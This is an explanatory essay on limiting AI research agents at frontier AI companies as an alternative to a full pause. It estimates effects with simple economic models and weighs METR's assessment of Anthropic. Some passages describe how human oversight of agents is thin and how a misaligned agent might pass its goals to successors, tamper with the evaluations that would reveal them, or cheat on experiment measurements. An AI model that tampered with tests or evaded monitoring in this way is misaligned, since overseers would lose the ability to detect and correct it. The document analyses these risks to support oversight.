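# Limits on AI Research Agents Inside AI Companies as a Partial Alternative to a Full Pause

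## What research agents do now, and what lies between no limits and a full pause

A research agent is an AI system that carries out AI research tasks over many steps, such as writing code and running experiments, inside the company that built it. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and the other companies that build the most capable models, known as frontier models, now run large numbers of these agents to help make the next generation of models. Some of the agents run on models that the public cannot yet use. Running these agents is a form of internal deployment, which means using a model inside the company that developed it, often before any public release.

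Stronger models make better research agents, which help build still stronger models, a loop called recursive self-improvement. It ranges from a model tidying up its successor's training code to a model designing its successor with no human involvement. The most drastic response is a full pause, which would halt all work that improves the capabilities of frontier models. A milder response is an autonomy cap, which would let research continue but limit what research agents may do, how many may run, or which models may serve as agents.

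### How a company builds a frontier model

The work starts when a researcher suspects that some change, such as a different mix of training text or a new way of scoring the model's answers, would give a better model for the same amount of computing power, or compute. To test the idea, someone writes the code, trains one small model with the change and one without, and compares the two. Many ideas fail at this point. The rest go on to bigger tests, because a gain in a small model can vanish in a large one.

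After that the company commits to a large training run, which can occupy thousands of chips for weeks or months. During pretraining, the model learns to predict text from an enormous collection. During post-training, which follows, it attempts tasks and receives a score, called the reward signal, that pushes it towards the behaviour the company wants. Staff watch the run throughout because an unnoticed fault can waste a lot of money. The last step is evaluation, which tests what the model can do and whether it behaves dangerously. Somebody then decides whether to release the model to the company's own staff, release it to the public, or send it back for more work.

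Agents now take part in all of these steps, but unevenly. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha et al., 2026), a report from the evaluation group Apollo Research, divides the work into execution, review and decision-making. Agents do nearly all of the execution. They write most of the research code, generate and filter text for pretraining, supply the reward signal in post-training, and produce test data and summarise findings in evaluation. They also do most of the reviewing of other agents' work; humans look at less than 0.01% of agent activity. People have kept more control over decision-making, which the report divides into direction-setting (choosing which questions to investigate and which experiments to run) and authorization (deciding whether to approve costly or hard-to-reverse steps, such as a large pretraining run or the deployment of a model).

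OpenAI divides the work between people and agents in about the same way. In September 2026 it announced that it had built an "automated research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. *Research acceleration* (OpenAI, 2026) says that people still choose what to work on, identify the promising ideas and findings, and decide whether to scale up, halt or release a system. Even at carrying out tasks, the agents have a mixed record. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported in November, using OpenAI's figures, that agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without human help and succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs, but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks in inference (running a finished model efficiently).

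It is less clear how much of the idea stage agents can manage. The best test so far is *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), which gave frontier agents six days and thousands of dollars of compute to answer the central questions of two unpublished papers, then had the papers' original authors grade the results. The agents did all of the engineering without help but made no substantial progress on the questions. They misjudged what counts as publishable, responded unimaginatively when a research design turned out to be flawed, backed out of dead ends badly, lost track of their resources and drifted from their instructions. Two papers is a tiny sample, and the test dates from July 2026, which is a long time ago in this field. But the result fits the companies' descriptions of agents working towards goals that people set.

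However, agents have begun to take over some decisions about research design. *Atria Dawn* (2026), a model developer's account of training its own systems, describes agents that designed workflows and decided how to revise experimental plans between rounds. Pistillo and colleagues cite an Anthropic project in which agents designed every experiment and the only meaningful human role was to set the direction.

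### How many agents, and how much of the work

In August 2026, about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering work at Anthropic at any one time, according to company figures that Pistillo and colleagues collected. By November 2026, Claude, Anthropic's family of models, was writing more than 90% of the code the company merged into its codebase. That share was in the low single digits in January 2025 and over 80% in May 2026, according to *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026).

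Anthropic also sorts its research work by how much of it the AI does. At the level "AI collaborates", agents do large parts of the work under close direction, while humans make the decisions and combine the pieces. More than 90% of the work is now at that level or above. At the higher level "AI leads", an agent completes most of a task from a general request, and humans supervise, correct its course and approve the output. Claude led less than 1% of Anthropic's research work in February 2026 and 26% in August. This is the published figure most relevant to autonomy caps, because it tracks how many of the smaller decisions humans have stopped making.

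OpenAI usually measures its use of agents in agent workdays. Pistillo and colleagues report that its research organisation was using 5.7 workdays of agent effort for every human workday in November 2026, up from the 3.1 in mid-August reported in Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says Its Team Relies on AI Coding Agents*. An agent workday is eight hours of agent runtime, as Popular AI (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI now runs 3.1 AI-agent workdays for every human research day*, and eight hours spent on a dead end count for as much as eight hours that produce a better model. The ratio therefore doesn't show that research is going almost six times as fast. Lines of code are not a reliable measure of progress either. Anthropic's engineers now produce about eight times as much code as they did a few years ago, but the company's *When AI builds itself* says this almost certainly overstates the real gain.

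Some measures are harder to inflate. Anthropic regularly asks each new model to make a piece of training code run faster. Tom's Hardware reported that Claude Opus 4 roughly tripled the original speed in May 2025, and that the then-unreleased Mythos Preview reached about 52 times the original speed in April 2026. But speeding up one piece of code doesn't mean the whole company works faster. In Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*, Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician at Bentley University, said in June that the coding figures pointed to a helpful technology and no "great leap". At the time, nobody outside the companies had the data to settle the question.

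### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The fullest attempt to settle it came on 5 November 2026 from METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates frontier AI systems. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff working at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) says the evaluators neither requested nor received access to the unreleased models.

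METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' capabilities on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate from March 2024 to October 2025, but would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. Most but not all of the METR team held this view.

Outsiders can inspect one part of the case, Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into a single score. In METR's main analysis, that score has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The interval seems too narrow because, as Brinsa explains, it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score and leaves out the choice of which models to include. Under other assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed, the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of those alternatives fit the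 data about equally well. When METR included models from all developers, it got 1.4. It suggested that Anthropic's earlier figures may be too low, or that Anthropic's models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models.

On the public numbers alone, a sceptic could hold that progress has barely quickened. METR's confidence in a doubling rests in large part on unpublished material. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses at the top that Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information and removed a majority of the evidence that the evaluators found most informative. Anthropic said the details could help other developers go faster. That may well be true, but readers have to take METR's word for the central finding. METR also disclosed that one member of its team received a job offer from Anthropic during the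 period and declined it, and that a colleague without the conflict reviewed that person's work.

Before METR became involved, the public had less information about how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. In August, Anthropic had stated that the speedup was significant, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version of the same document, it gave a central estimate just below 2 and said the true figure might be higher. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97.

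METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration by October 2026, but called the guess substantially uncertain. It was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. Other factors probably played a large part in late 2025, and one Anthropic researcher thought hiring was likely the biggest. According to Brinsa, another said that researchers sometimes left an idea untested if it needed a day or two of coding, and that they now test far more ideas with AI assistance. In that example AI is helping people do research, and METR found that it could not yet make highly significant, fully autonomous contributions to the most important parts of model training, though staff reported "signs of life".

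In informal emoji polls on Slack, Anthropic staff said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR's assessment treated this as very loose evidence, but a twelvefold gain for researchers and a twofold gain in progress can both be true. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) explains why with simple arithmetic. (Ajeya Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment.) A model's capability depends on training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the methods. Suppose that compute and methods used to contribute equally to growth, one unit each. To double total growth from two units to four while compute still adds one, methods must add three, so they have to improve three times as fast. Improving methods takes both researchers' labour and compute for experiments. If the two matter equally and experiment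 compute grows no faster than before, labour has to rise by the square of the speed-up, so a speed-up of two to three times requires four to nine times as much labour. Faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner, and Cotra's final guess is that labour must rise about tenfold. This result depends heavily on the assumed equal weights, and Cotra calls it very uncertain.

The public knows least about whether the acceleration will continue. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR saw no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year. The analysis behind that finding is redacted, which Mowshowitz (2026) complains about in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. A companion document, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk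 from its models of mid-July was low, but considers it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

### The range of restrictions

The range starts with no limits at all. No leading company is quite there, because people at each one still approve the largest decisions, but they do so by choice and could stop. The next step is to require disclosure. Pistillo and colleagues propose that companies tell the US government which decisions they reserve for humans, such as those on large training runs, internal deployments and the shutdown of agents, and report any case in which an agent made such a decision anyway. This would not restrict agents, but it would give a regulator some of the information needed for any stricter rule.

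The autonomy caps come next, and there are four main designs:

- A launch ban restricts who may start a training run: agents may prepare one, but a human has to set it going.
- A waiting period restricts which models may serve as agents, by keeping a newly trained model out of capabilities research (research meant to make future models more capable) for a set time.
- An approval rule restricts each experiment, because a named human must agree before an agent may run it.
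- An agent limit restricts quantity, through a ceiling on how many research agents run at once or on the compute they use.

The list runs very roughly from narrow to broad, but how strict a cap is depends mostly on the number it sets. At a company that runs 30,000 agents, a ceiling of 100,000 would change nothing, while a ceiling of 3,000 would force the company to choose nine-tenths of its agents to switch off. Similarly, a waiting period could last two weeks or two years, and an approval rule may do little if one person can approve a thousand experiments with a single click. However severe a limit sounds, it is binding only if the company would do more without it.

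A full pause is the strictest option. In June 2026 Anthropic said the world would benefit from having the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier development, so that society and research on alignment (the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend) could keep up. But it said it would slow down or stop only if the other leading companies did so too, in a way that outsiders could verify. In Scientific American, Giansiracusa put the chances at "zero".

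Even the strictest cap on research agents would allow much more progress than a full pause, and METR's central figures give a rough idea of the difference. If the rate of progress has doubled, and AI is responsible for 80% of the increase, then a company that switched off every research agent would fall back to about 1.2 times its old rate. The true figure might be lower, since agents have helped to use up the easier ideas and humans alone would face the harder ones. But even the old rate was fast enough to take the industry from chatbots to research agents in a few years. So autonomy caps can't stop progress, but they can remove most of the recent acceleration and prevent more of it, which matters a good deal if AI is about to speed up AI research even further.

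### Slowing progress and keeping control

People want to restrict research agents for two reasons. One is pacing, which means delaying the arrival of models with a given capability to leave more time for safety research, lawmaking and public debate. The other is to keep humans informed about what the agents are doing and able to stop it.

The demand for control arises because no company can yet guarantee that its agents pursue the goals it intends. An agent with other goals that helps to train its successor could pass those goals on, or tamper with the tests that would reveal them. The successor would be more capable, and could do the same to the model after it. Pistillo and colleagues call this a "misalignment cycle", and argue that it could begin at today's pace, without explosive acceleration. Human oversight also gets weaker as the agents take on more. Other AI systems filter what human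 reviewers see, the volume of work pushes reviewers towards approving it without careful checks, and once agents choose the research questions, people may lose sight of which goals the work serves.

A limit can slow research without doing much for human oversight, or the reverse. If a company that used to run 30,000 agents were capped at 3,000, its research would very likely slow down. But if its reviewers carried on as before, the share of agent activity that a human checks would rise tenfold, from under 0.01% to under 0.1%, and almost all of it would still go unchecked. A ban on agents launching training runs does the opposite. A person can start a run that lasts for weeks in a few minutes, so the ban causes almost no delay, but it ensures that at least one human knows about the run and had a chance to refuse it. Whether a waiting period improves oversight depends on what staff do during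 it. If they test the new model, they may learn something that changes their minds about using it; if they don't, the company has a delay and no new knowledge. An approval rule could achieve both aims, or neither if the reviewer agrees to everything within seconds.

Agents do safety research as well as capabilities research, and OpenAI says one of its reasons for building automated researchers is that they could include an automated alignment researcher. A cap on all agents would therefore slow the work that is supposed to make the next model controllable. If the cap exempts safety research, someone has to tell the two kinds of work apart and check how the company classifies them. METR had planned to examine how Anthropic divides its compute between capabilities and safety, but Bot Mutiny records that Anthropic dropped this check partway through the assessment, before METR had reached any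 conclusion.

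## How to work out what a limit would slow

A cap that switches off nine-tenths of a company's research agents would reduce its progress by less than nine-tenths, and possibly by almost nothing. Research takes human judgement, agent labour and compute for experiments, and the effect of a limit depends on which of these the company is short of. A few formulas help to estimate that effect, although most of their inputs are rough.

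### Amdahl's law

Speeding up one part of a job helps less and less as the other parts come to take most of the time. Amdahl's law, which dates from 1967 and originally concerned computer processors, puts this into a formula. If a share p of the work goes N times faster and the rest goes no faster, the whole job speeds up by

S = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/N)

S stays below 1/(1 − p) however large N gets. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) applies the formula to AI agents, treating routine tasks as the part that speeds up and tasks that need new human thinking as the part that doesn't.

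Suppose a project used to take 100 hours, with 90 spent writing code and running experiments and 10 spent on human decisions. If agents do the 90 hours of work ten times as fast, the project takes 9 + 10 = 19 hours, a speed-up of 5.3. If they do it a hundred times as fast, the project takes 10.9 hours, a speed-up of 9.2. The second tenfold increase in agent speed makes the project less than twice as fast, because human decisions now take up 92% of the time.

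Extra human steps therefore lengthen a project by a larger percentage as agents get faster. Two hours of extra review would lengthen the original project by 2% and the project with the fastest agents by 18%. Halving the speed of those agents would lengthen that faster project by only 8%.

The same reasoning applies to AI progress as a whole. *My picture of the present in AI* estimates that making engineering 1.6 times as fast speeds up overall progress by only 15–20%, partly because engineering is just some of the labour and better methods account for perhaps 60–80% of progress.

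But Amdahl's law assumes that a company keeps doing the same work in the same proportions, and companies with cheap agents may take on more of the work that agents do well. A comment on Thomas Kwa's July 2026 note for METR gives a way to check this. If coding used to take half a researcher's time, and the other half were a strict bottleneck, even instant coding could at most double useful code output. Anthropic's engineers produce about eight times as much code as they used to. Either much of the extra code contributes little to research, which Kwa considers possible, or the human steps slow research less than the formula implies.

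The human share of the work can also shrink. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models more efficient agents as supplying more labour for tasks they can already do, and more capable agents as also taking over tasks that only humans could do before. If agents took over half of the ten hours of decisions in the example, the maximum speed-up would rise from 10 to 20. An agent limit does not change this maximum. A waiting period, which keeps the most capable model out of research, also delays any increase in the maximum.

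### Delay and throughput

A company runs many experiments at once, so a wait before each one needn't reduce the number it completes. Suppose it has enough chips to run 100 experiments at a time and each takes 20 hours, so it completes 120 a day. If every experiment must wait four hours for approval, staff can submit requests early enough to keep the chips in use, and the company still completes 120 a day.

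The wait does slow research in which each experiment depends on the result of the last. Each step takes 24 hours instead of 20, so the work moves 17% more slowly. The company can recover some of this time by requesting approval for several possible next steps before it knows which one it will need.

Planning ahead doesn't help with a ceiling on approvals. If reviewers may approve only 60 experiments a day, the company completes 60 a day instead of 120. It will drop the least promising ones first, so it should lose less than half of the useful results. A ceiling of 200 a day would have no effect.

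A delay can also become a ceiling without anyone changing the rule. Anthropic expects human review to become the bottleneck if people can't review code as fast as Claude writes it. If agents submit 120 experiment requests a day and reviewers can handle 110, the queue grows by ten a day, and after a month a new request waits almost three days. The company then completes 110 experiments a day, no matter how long it is willing to wait for each one.

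AI research already involves some delays that adding agents can't remove. A large training run can take three months or more, according to *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, and more agents would not shorten the wait for a run of a given length. But the company can choose a shorter run, and when methods improve fast enough, it can avoid most of the delay and still keep a large gain. Tom Davidson, who studied the possible acceleration of AI research while at the funder Open Philanthropy, gave an example in a talk at Anthropic in September 2023. If better methods had made training 10,000 times as efficient, a company could train for one month instead of three and still keep a gain of more than 3,000-fold.

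### Agent labour and experiment compute

Agents can think of experiments and write the code, but most ideas still need a test, and tests need chips. Economists describe such combinations with a production function, a formula that turns amounts of inputs into an amount of output. A common one is

Y = (aL^r + (1 − a)K^r)^(1/r)

Here Y is research output, L is agent labour, K is compute for experiments and a is the weight on labour. The number r sets how easily one input can replace the other. Economists usually quote the elasticity of substitution, 1/(1 − r), which measures how far a company shifts its mix of inputs when their relative price changes by 1%. Extra labour can make up for missing compute fairly well when the elasticity is above 1. Below 1, each input is of limited use without more of the other, and at 0 the company needs them in a fixed ratio, like wheels and car bodies.

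With a = 0.5 and K = 1, a limit that cuts L from 100 to 10 lowers output by about 8%, from 1.98 to 1.82, if r = −1. As r approaches 0, the formula becomes the square root of L × K, and the same cut lowers output by about 68%, from 10 to 3.16. The table adds two other cuts and a case where substitution is easier.

| Cut | r = −1 (elasticity 0.5) | r → 0 (elasticity 1) | r = 0.5 (elasticity 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
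| Agents from 100 to 10, compute stays at 1 | −8% | −68% | −86% |
| Compute from 1 to 0.1, agents stay at 100 | −90% | −68% | −12% |
| Agents from 1 to 0.1, compute stays at 1 | −82% | −68% | −57% |

With r = −1 and one unit of compute, output can't go above 2 however many agents the company runs, and 100 units of agent labour already bring it to 1.98. Most of the agents are waiting for chips, so losing them barely reduces output, whereas losing compute reduces it sharply. But if the company starts with only one unit of agent labour, a tenfold cut in that labour reduces output by 82%. A low elasticity therefore makes an agent limit harmless only if compute is already the scarce input.

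A company's spending suggests which input is scarce. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, use the standard result that if a company divides its research budget sensibly, a 1% cut in an input reduces output by 1% times that input's share of the budget. The 8% case describes a company that spends about 1% of its budget on agents. If the share were 20%, a tenfold cut would reduce output by about 37% with an elasticity of 1 and 64% with an elasticity of 0.5, though the company could reduce the loss by using the idle agents' chips for experiments.

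The agents' share of research spending may be the most useful number for judging an agent limit, but Cunningham and colleagues found no public data on it. They cite OpenAI's statement in July 2026 that the share of research compute going to internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. A company would have little reason to increase that share so much if its agents spent most of their time waiting for chips. However, the share may have started near zero, and Cunningham and colleagues think it is probably still low. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* lists the allocation of compute as one of three things the company wants the public to be able to track.

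### Attempts to measure the elasticity

The price of compute has fallen a great deal relative to researchers' pay. If companies responded by using much more compute per researcher, that would suggest that one can replace the other. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, looked for this pattern at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek. They had 27 observations from 2014 to 2024, each covering one company in one year. They regressed research compute per employee on the ratio of wages to compute prices, both in logarithms, and allowed for fixed differences between the companies.

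This gave an elasticity of 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34. With that elasticity, a tenfold cut in agents would reduce output by 87% in the worked example.

Whitfill and Wu then tried a different assumption, that experiments may have to grow along with frontier models because researchers may learn little about a very large model from an experiment on a small one. They replaced raw compute with the number of near-frontier experiments a company could run, which is its research compute divided by its training compute, with a fixed adjustment for what smaller tests can show. Frontier models have grown so quickly that the price of one such experiment has risen faster than wages. The estimated elasticity was −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18. A negative value makes no sense in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If the elasticity is zero, the same cut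 in agents would not slow research.

The contrast between the two estimates held in most of their checks, including one limited to DeepMind, which has the best wage data. The high estimate looks less reliable than the low one. It fell to 1.49 when they used only data from 2020 onwards, and below 1, to 0.89, when they calculated compute prices differently.

Neither number is very reliable, mainly because Whitfill and Wu couldn't observe research compute. They took a press report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training in 2024, and applied that ratio to every company in every year. The regression uses only changes, so the exact ratio doesn't matter if it stayed constant. But a constant ratio also means that the number of near-frontier experiments, which is an input in the second version, never changed. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that this estimate "could be badly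 wrong". Cunningham and colleagues cite a very different figure for OpenAI in 2024, with 90% of research and development compute going to experiments and 10% to final training runs. The data also end before agents did much research, so they describe how human researchers combine with compute.

Research from 2026 hasn't settled the matter. Cunningham and colleagues call the evidence inconclusive and suggest that companies randomly vary how much labour and compute teams get, then measure what they produce. It would be easier to ask managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* calls the evidence on compute bottlenecks mixed, because nobody knows whether the necessary experiments will keep growing as frontier models grow. Researchers can already extrapolate some results from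 very small models, and might learn to do it better.

Davidson suggested other ways that plentiful labour could save compute. Agents could find bugs before an experiment starts, stop it as soon as the answer is clear, and get more out of the results. They could also work on improvements that need few large experiments, such as better prompts and tools. These are good reasons to doubt that the elasticity is zero, but they don't show that it is above 1.

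Some analysts assume an elasticity of 1. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) uses an equation from Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, in which progress in methods is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. Under this equation, labour must rise 3.5-fold to double the rate of progress, which matches Kwa's guess about when Anthropic's research would reach twice its unassisted speed. A tenfold cut in labour would reduce progress by 72%, and a tenfold cut in compute would reduce it by 65%. Labour here includes people as well as agents, so switching off nine-tenths of the agents would reduce progress by less than 72%.

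Tadepalli disputes METR's guess that AI caused about 80% of Anthropic's acceleration. When AI makes researchers more productive, their employer has a strong incentive to buy them more compute for experiments, and Tadepalli calculates that counting this extra compute separately brings AI's share below half. He concludes that rules should restrict research compute. Josh You reports in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that the company spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, up from $433 million in all of 2023, though not all of this was for research. But if Anthropic bought experiment compute because its agents could use it, limiting agents would also weaken its reason to buy more.

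### What less compute would do

Two models estimate the effect of restricting compute itself, and both treat compute as the main bottleneck.

The AI Futures Model simulates the automation of AI research. In a modified version, cutting a company's research compute by 90% would make takeoff, the period in which AI takes over AI research and progress speeds up, about 6 times slower (80% interval 3.5 to 8). This cut is a much broader restriction than an agent limit, because the company has to reduce experiments, agents and final training runs by the same proportion.

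The slowdown is less than tenfold because better methods can make up for some of the missing chips. But the company has to find more of them to reach the same capability, and each one is harder to find than the last. In the simplified mathematics behind the estimate, the slowdown is

N = 10^((e + b)/(1 + b))

where e is the percentage by which research effort falls when experiment compute falls by 1%, and b measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If b is very large, progress slows by the full factor of ten. If b is zero, it slows only as much as research effort does. Values of e = 0.55 and b = 1, chosen purely for illustration, give a slowdown of about 6.

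The estimate also assumes that capability grows as if the company had one continuous training run that it never had to restart, which probably makes the slowdown look too small. The comparison is with a company whose compute stays frozen, so the gap with a company that keeps buying chips would be wider. The slowdown also depends on when the cut is made, and is about 5 if the cut comes two years before AI can take over a company's coding.

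Most of the uncertainty comes from the current rate of improvement in methods, which is set at perhaps tenfold a year in the model. The published estimates collected by Cunningham and colleagues range from 1.5-fold a year, for the pretraining of small models, to tenfold for all methods together. *The least understood driver of AI progress*, from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, warns that relaxing some statistical assumptions could change such estimates by almost a factor of ten, so the true range for the slowdown is probably wider than 3.5 to 8. Epoch AI also thinks much of the measured improvement may come from a few changes that help more at larger scale. If so, a company without compute would get less out of its agents' ideas, and a compute limit would slow progress more than the simple formulas suggest.

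*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) considers slower growth in compute instead of a sudden cut. It measures an AI agent's capability by the length of the software tasks the agent can complete half of the time, where length is how long a task takes a person. From 2019 to 2025, this task length doubled about every seven months while compute also grew steadily. In the paper's model, halving the growth rate of compute halves the growth rate of task length, which would then double about every fourteen months.

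In the model, task length depends on training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the methods, and methods improve at a rate that depends only on compute for experiments and on how hard new ideas are to find. So if both kinds of compute grow half as fast, both sources of progress slow by half. Whitfill and colleagues checked part of this on the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families. Models within each family use the same methods but different amounts of compute. Task length rose with compute at roughly the predicted rate, though it levelled off somewhat among the largest models.

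The main version of the model leaves out labour, so in it a limit on agents that left compute unchanged would have no effect, and agents alone could never set off a rapid acceleration. Whitfill and colleagues made this assumption partly for simplicity. They also sketch a version with human labour, in which slower growth in either labour or compute slows progress.

Newer evidence casts doubt on the simple version. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* puts the doubling time at about four months, and Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that its index of capabilities has grown 90% faster since April 2024. The model could explain this if compute had also started to grow faster. METR was confident that training compute couldn't explain Anthropic's acceleration. The remaining explanations are experiment compute, as Tadepalli argues, or something the model omits. The change in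 2024 coincided with the rise of reasoning models, and agents are an obvious possible cause of some of the speedup since then.

Recursive self-improvement complicates all these calculations, because a limit that slows progress also weakens later agents. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that this feedback would keep AI progress accelerating without more people or chips only if each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index made research about 15% more productive. They put the actual figure at 9%, based on Anthropic staff's reports of a fourfold gain, and think that is too high.

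On those numbers, each improvement in methods leads to a further one 0.6 times as large, and the whole series adds up to 2.5 times the original. A lasting limit would therefore eventually prevent about 2.5 times as much progress as its direct effect alone. If the staff overestimated their gains and the true ratio is 0.3, the multiplier is only 1.4. But Cunningham and colleagues believe the feedback is getting stronger, and the multiplier grows without bound as the ratio approaches 1. The same limit could therefore prevent much more progress a year or two from now than it would today.

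## Requiring human approval for each experiment

An approval rule requires a person to approve each experiment before an agent can run it. The agent submits a proposal that includes the experiment's purpose, its code, the compute it needs and the expected result. A named employee then approves, amends or refuses the proposal. The company enforces the decision by setting its job scheduler, the software that assigns waiting jobs to chips, to accept only approved jobs.

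The expected result is useful after the experiment has run. If an agent predicts that a new method will save 2% of training compute and the run shows a saving of 40%, somebody should check whether there was a bug or the agent cheated on the measurement.

Approval has to apply to a particular version of the code, or an agent could run something the reviewer never saw. The scheduler can compare each job with the approved version and reject any that differs. But new code often crashes on the first run, and sending every typo fix back to a reviewer would waste a lot of time. A company would probably let agents make small fixes without new approval, and would then have to decide which fixes count as small.

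Anthropic may adopt a similar requirement. Pistillo and colleagues point out that in a November filing for its stock market listing, the company said it was considering human review and approval of "certain decisions" as agents take on more research. It has not said which decisions.

### What counts as one experiment

Suppose an agent is searching for the best settings for a training method. It tries ten values for each of three settings and runs every combination three times to average out random variation. Researchers call these 3,000 training runs a sweep and would normally regard them as a single experiment.

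If every run in a 3,000-run sweep needs approval, the reviewer gets 3,000 forms that differ by a few numbers and learns almost nothing after the first. Requiring one approval for the whole sweep is more sensible, but an agent may look at the first hundred results, drop the rest of the plan and try something new. If the original approval still covers this work, the reviewer has approved experiments that nobody had thought of at the time.

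The definition also determines how many reviewers the company needs. Anthropic had about 30,000 agents at work at any one time in August. If each agent proposed one experiment a day and each proposal took ten minutes to review, the reviews would take 5,000 hours a day, or 625 people working eight-hour days. At one minute per proposal, they would take 500 hours, or about 63 people. The table adds a stricter and a looser definition.

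| What needs approval | Proposals a day | Reviewers at ten minutes each | Reviewers at one minute each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every run, at 100 runs per agent | 3,000,000 | 62,500 | 6,250 |
| One experiment per agent | 30,000 | 625 | 63 |
| One plan for each group of 100 agents | 300 | 6 | 1 |

Agents also work at weekends, so keeping 625 reviewers on duty every day would take 875 people on five-day weeks. Anthropic has more than 3,500 employees (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention*). Reviewing every run would therefore be a full-time job for up to a quarter of the company, which makes it infeasible.

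With numbers like these, a company can hire reviewers, run fewer experiments or have reviewers read less about each one. Reading less is by far the easiest. A reviewer who reads 250 words a minute can read 2,500 words in ten minutes, which may be enough to cover the purpose, the plan and the most important parts of the code. In one minute, the same reviewer can read a short summary.

Requiring human approval for each experiment might not reduce the number of experiments at all if the rule doesn't control how fast people review. Suppose a company has 100 reviewers and its agents submit 30,000 proposals a day. At ten minutes per proposal, the reviewers could approve only 4,800 a day, which would severely limit research. At 96 seconds per proposal, they could approve all 30,000 and the company would still comply with the rule.

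### How much people review today

At present, people spend far less than a minute, on average, reviewing each experiment. Pistillo and colleagues report from Anthropic's own documents that AI monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts (records of what an agent did) each week as potentially harmful, and that people read about 50 of them. The monitors flag one or two in every thousand transcripts, which implies a total of 50 to 100 million a week, of which people read no more than one in a million. These figures cover only Anthropic's most-used internal platform.

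Other AI systems filter and summarise the flags before a person sees a flagged transcript. Anthropic acknowledges that it has not extensively tested the summaries or the human reviewers. OpenAI's monitors sent people between one in 10,000 and one in 100,000 of the transcripts from its internal coding agents.

But these figures count only dedicated safety reviews, which look for misbehaviour after it has happened. They leave out the engineer who asks an agent for an experiment and reads the result. That engineer knows the project and would be the obvious person to approve the proposal, but also wants the experiment to run. A reviewer from another team would be more independent but would need longer to understand what the agent was trying to do.

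Engineers can't read everything their agents write. Hochstein (2026), in *Anthropic and the changing nature of work*, highlights an estimate that an Anthropic engineer or researcher would need 424 hours to read one week of agent output. That is a week of full-time work for ten or eleven people. An approval rule requires much less reading, since a proposal is far shorter than everything an agent writes while preparing it. But a reviewer who wants to know how the agent arrived at a proposal will have to rely on a selection or summary of what it wrote.

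One clear advantage of requiring approval over monitoring is that no experiment runs while the reviewer is deciding. In an incident that OpenAI disclosed in September, its monitoring system flagged an agent's behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began to look at it three minutes later, but the run continued for another two and a half hours before someone stopped it. The advantage would matter even more if many cases needed review at once. Pistillo and colleagues imagine an incident that produces 5,000 flags. At 50 a week, people would need almost two years to read them, although staff would surely speed up in an emergency. Agents could keep running until someone read their flags, while under an approval rule a backlog would only delay experiments.

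### Agents already spend most of their time waiting

Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026), in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, found that Claude sessions spend around 80% of their time waiting for human input. They call human attention the bottleneck for agents' output. These findings do not imply that Anthropic would go five times as fast without people, or that an approval rule would make little difference because the agents are already waiting.

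*The Agent Workforce Kit* (Dominguez, 2026) makes clear that the figure describes interactive sessions, in which a person and an agent take turns. Agents that work for hours in the background may wait much less. A waiting agent also does not necessarily leave chips idle, because the company can run other agents on them.

A high waiting share doesn't mean that the person is slow. If an engineer attends to five sessions in turn, each session can spend 80% of its time waiting while the engineer works without a break. *Measuring AI Agent Concurrency*, from Jellyfish Research, similarly reports that people who use several agents usually work with one while the others idle or do simple tasks, so opening more sessions adds little output. Hochstein also notes that Wilmers and colleagues never discuss whether keeping agents busy matters to the business.

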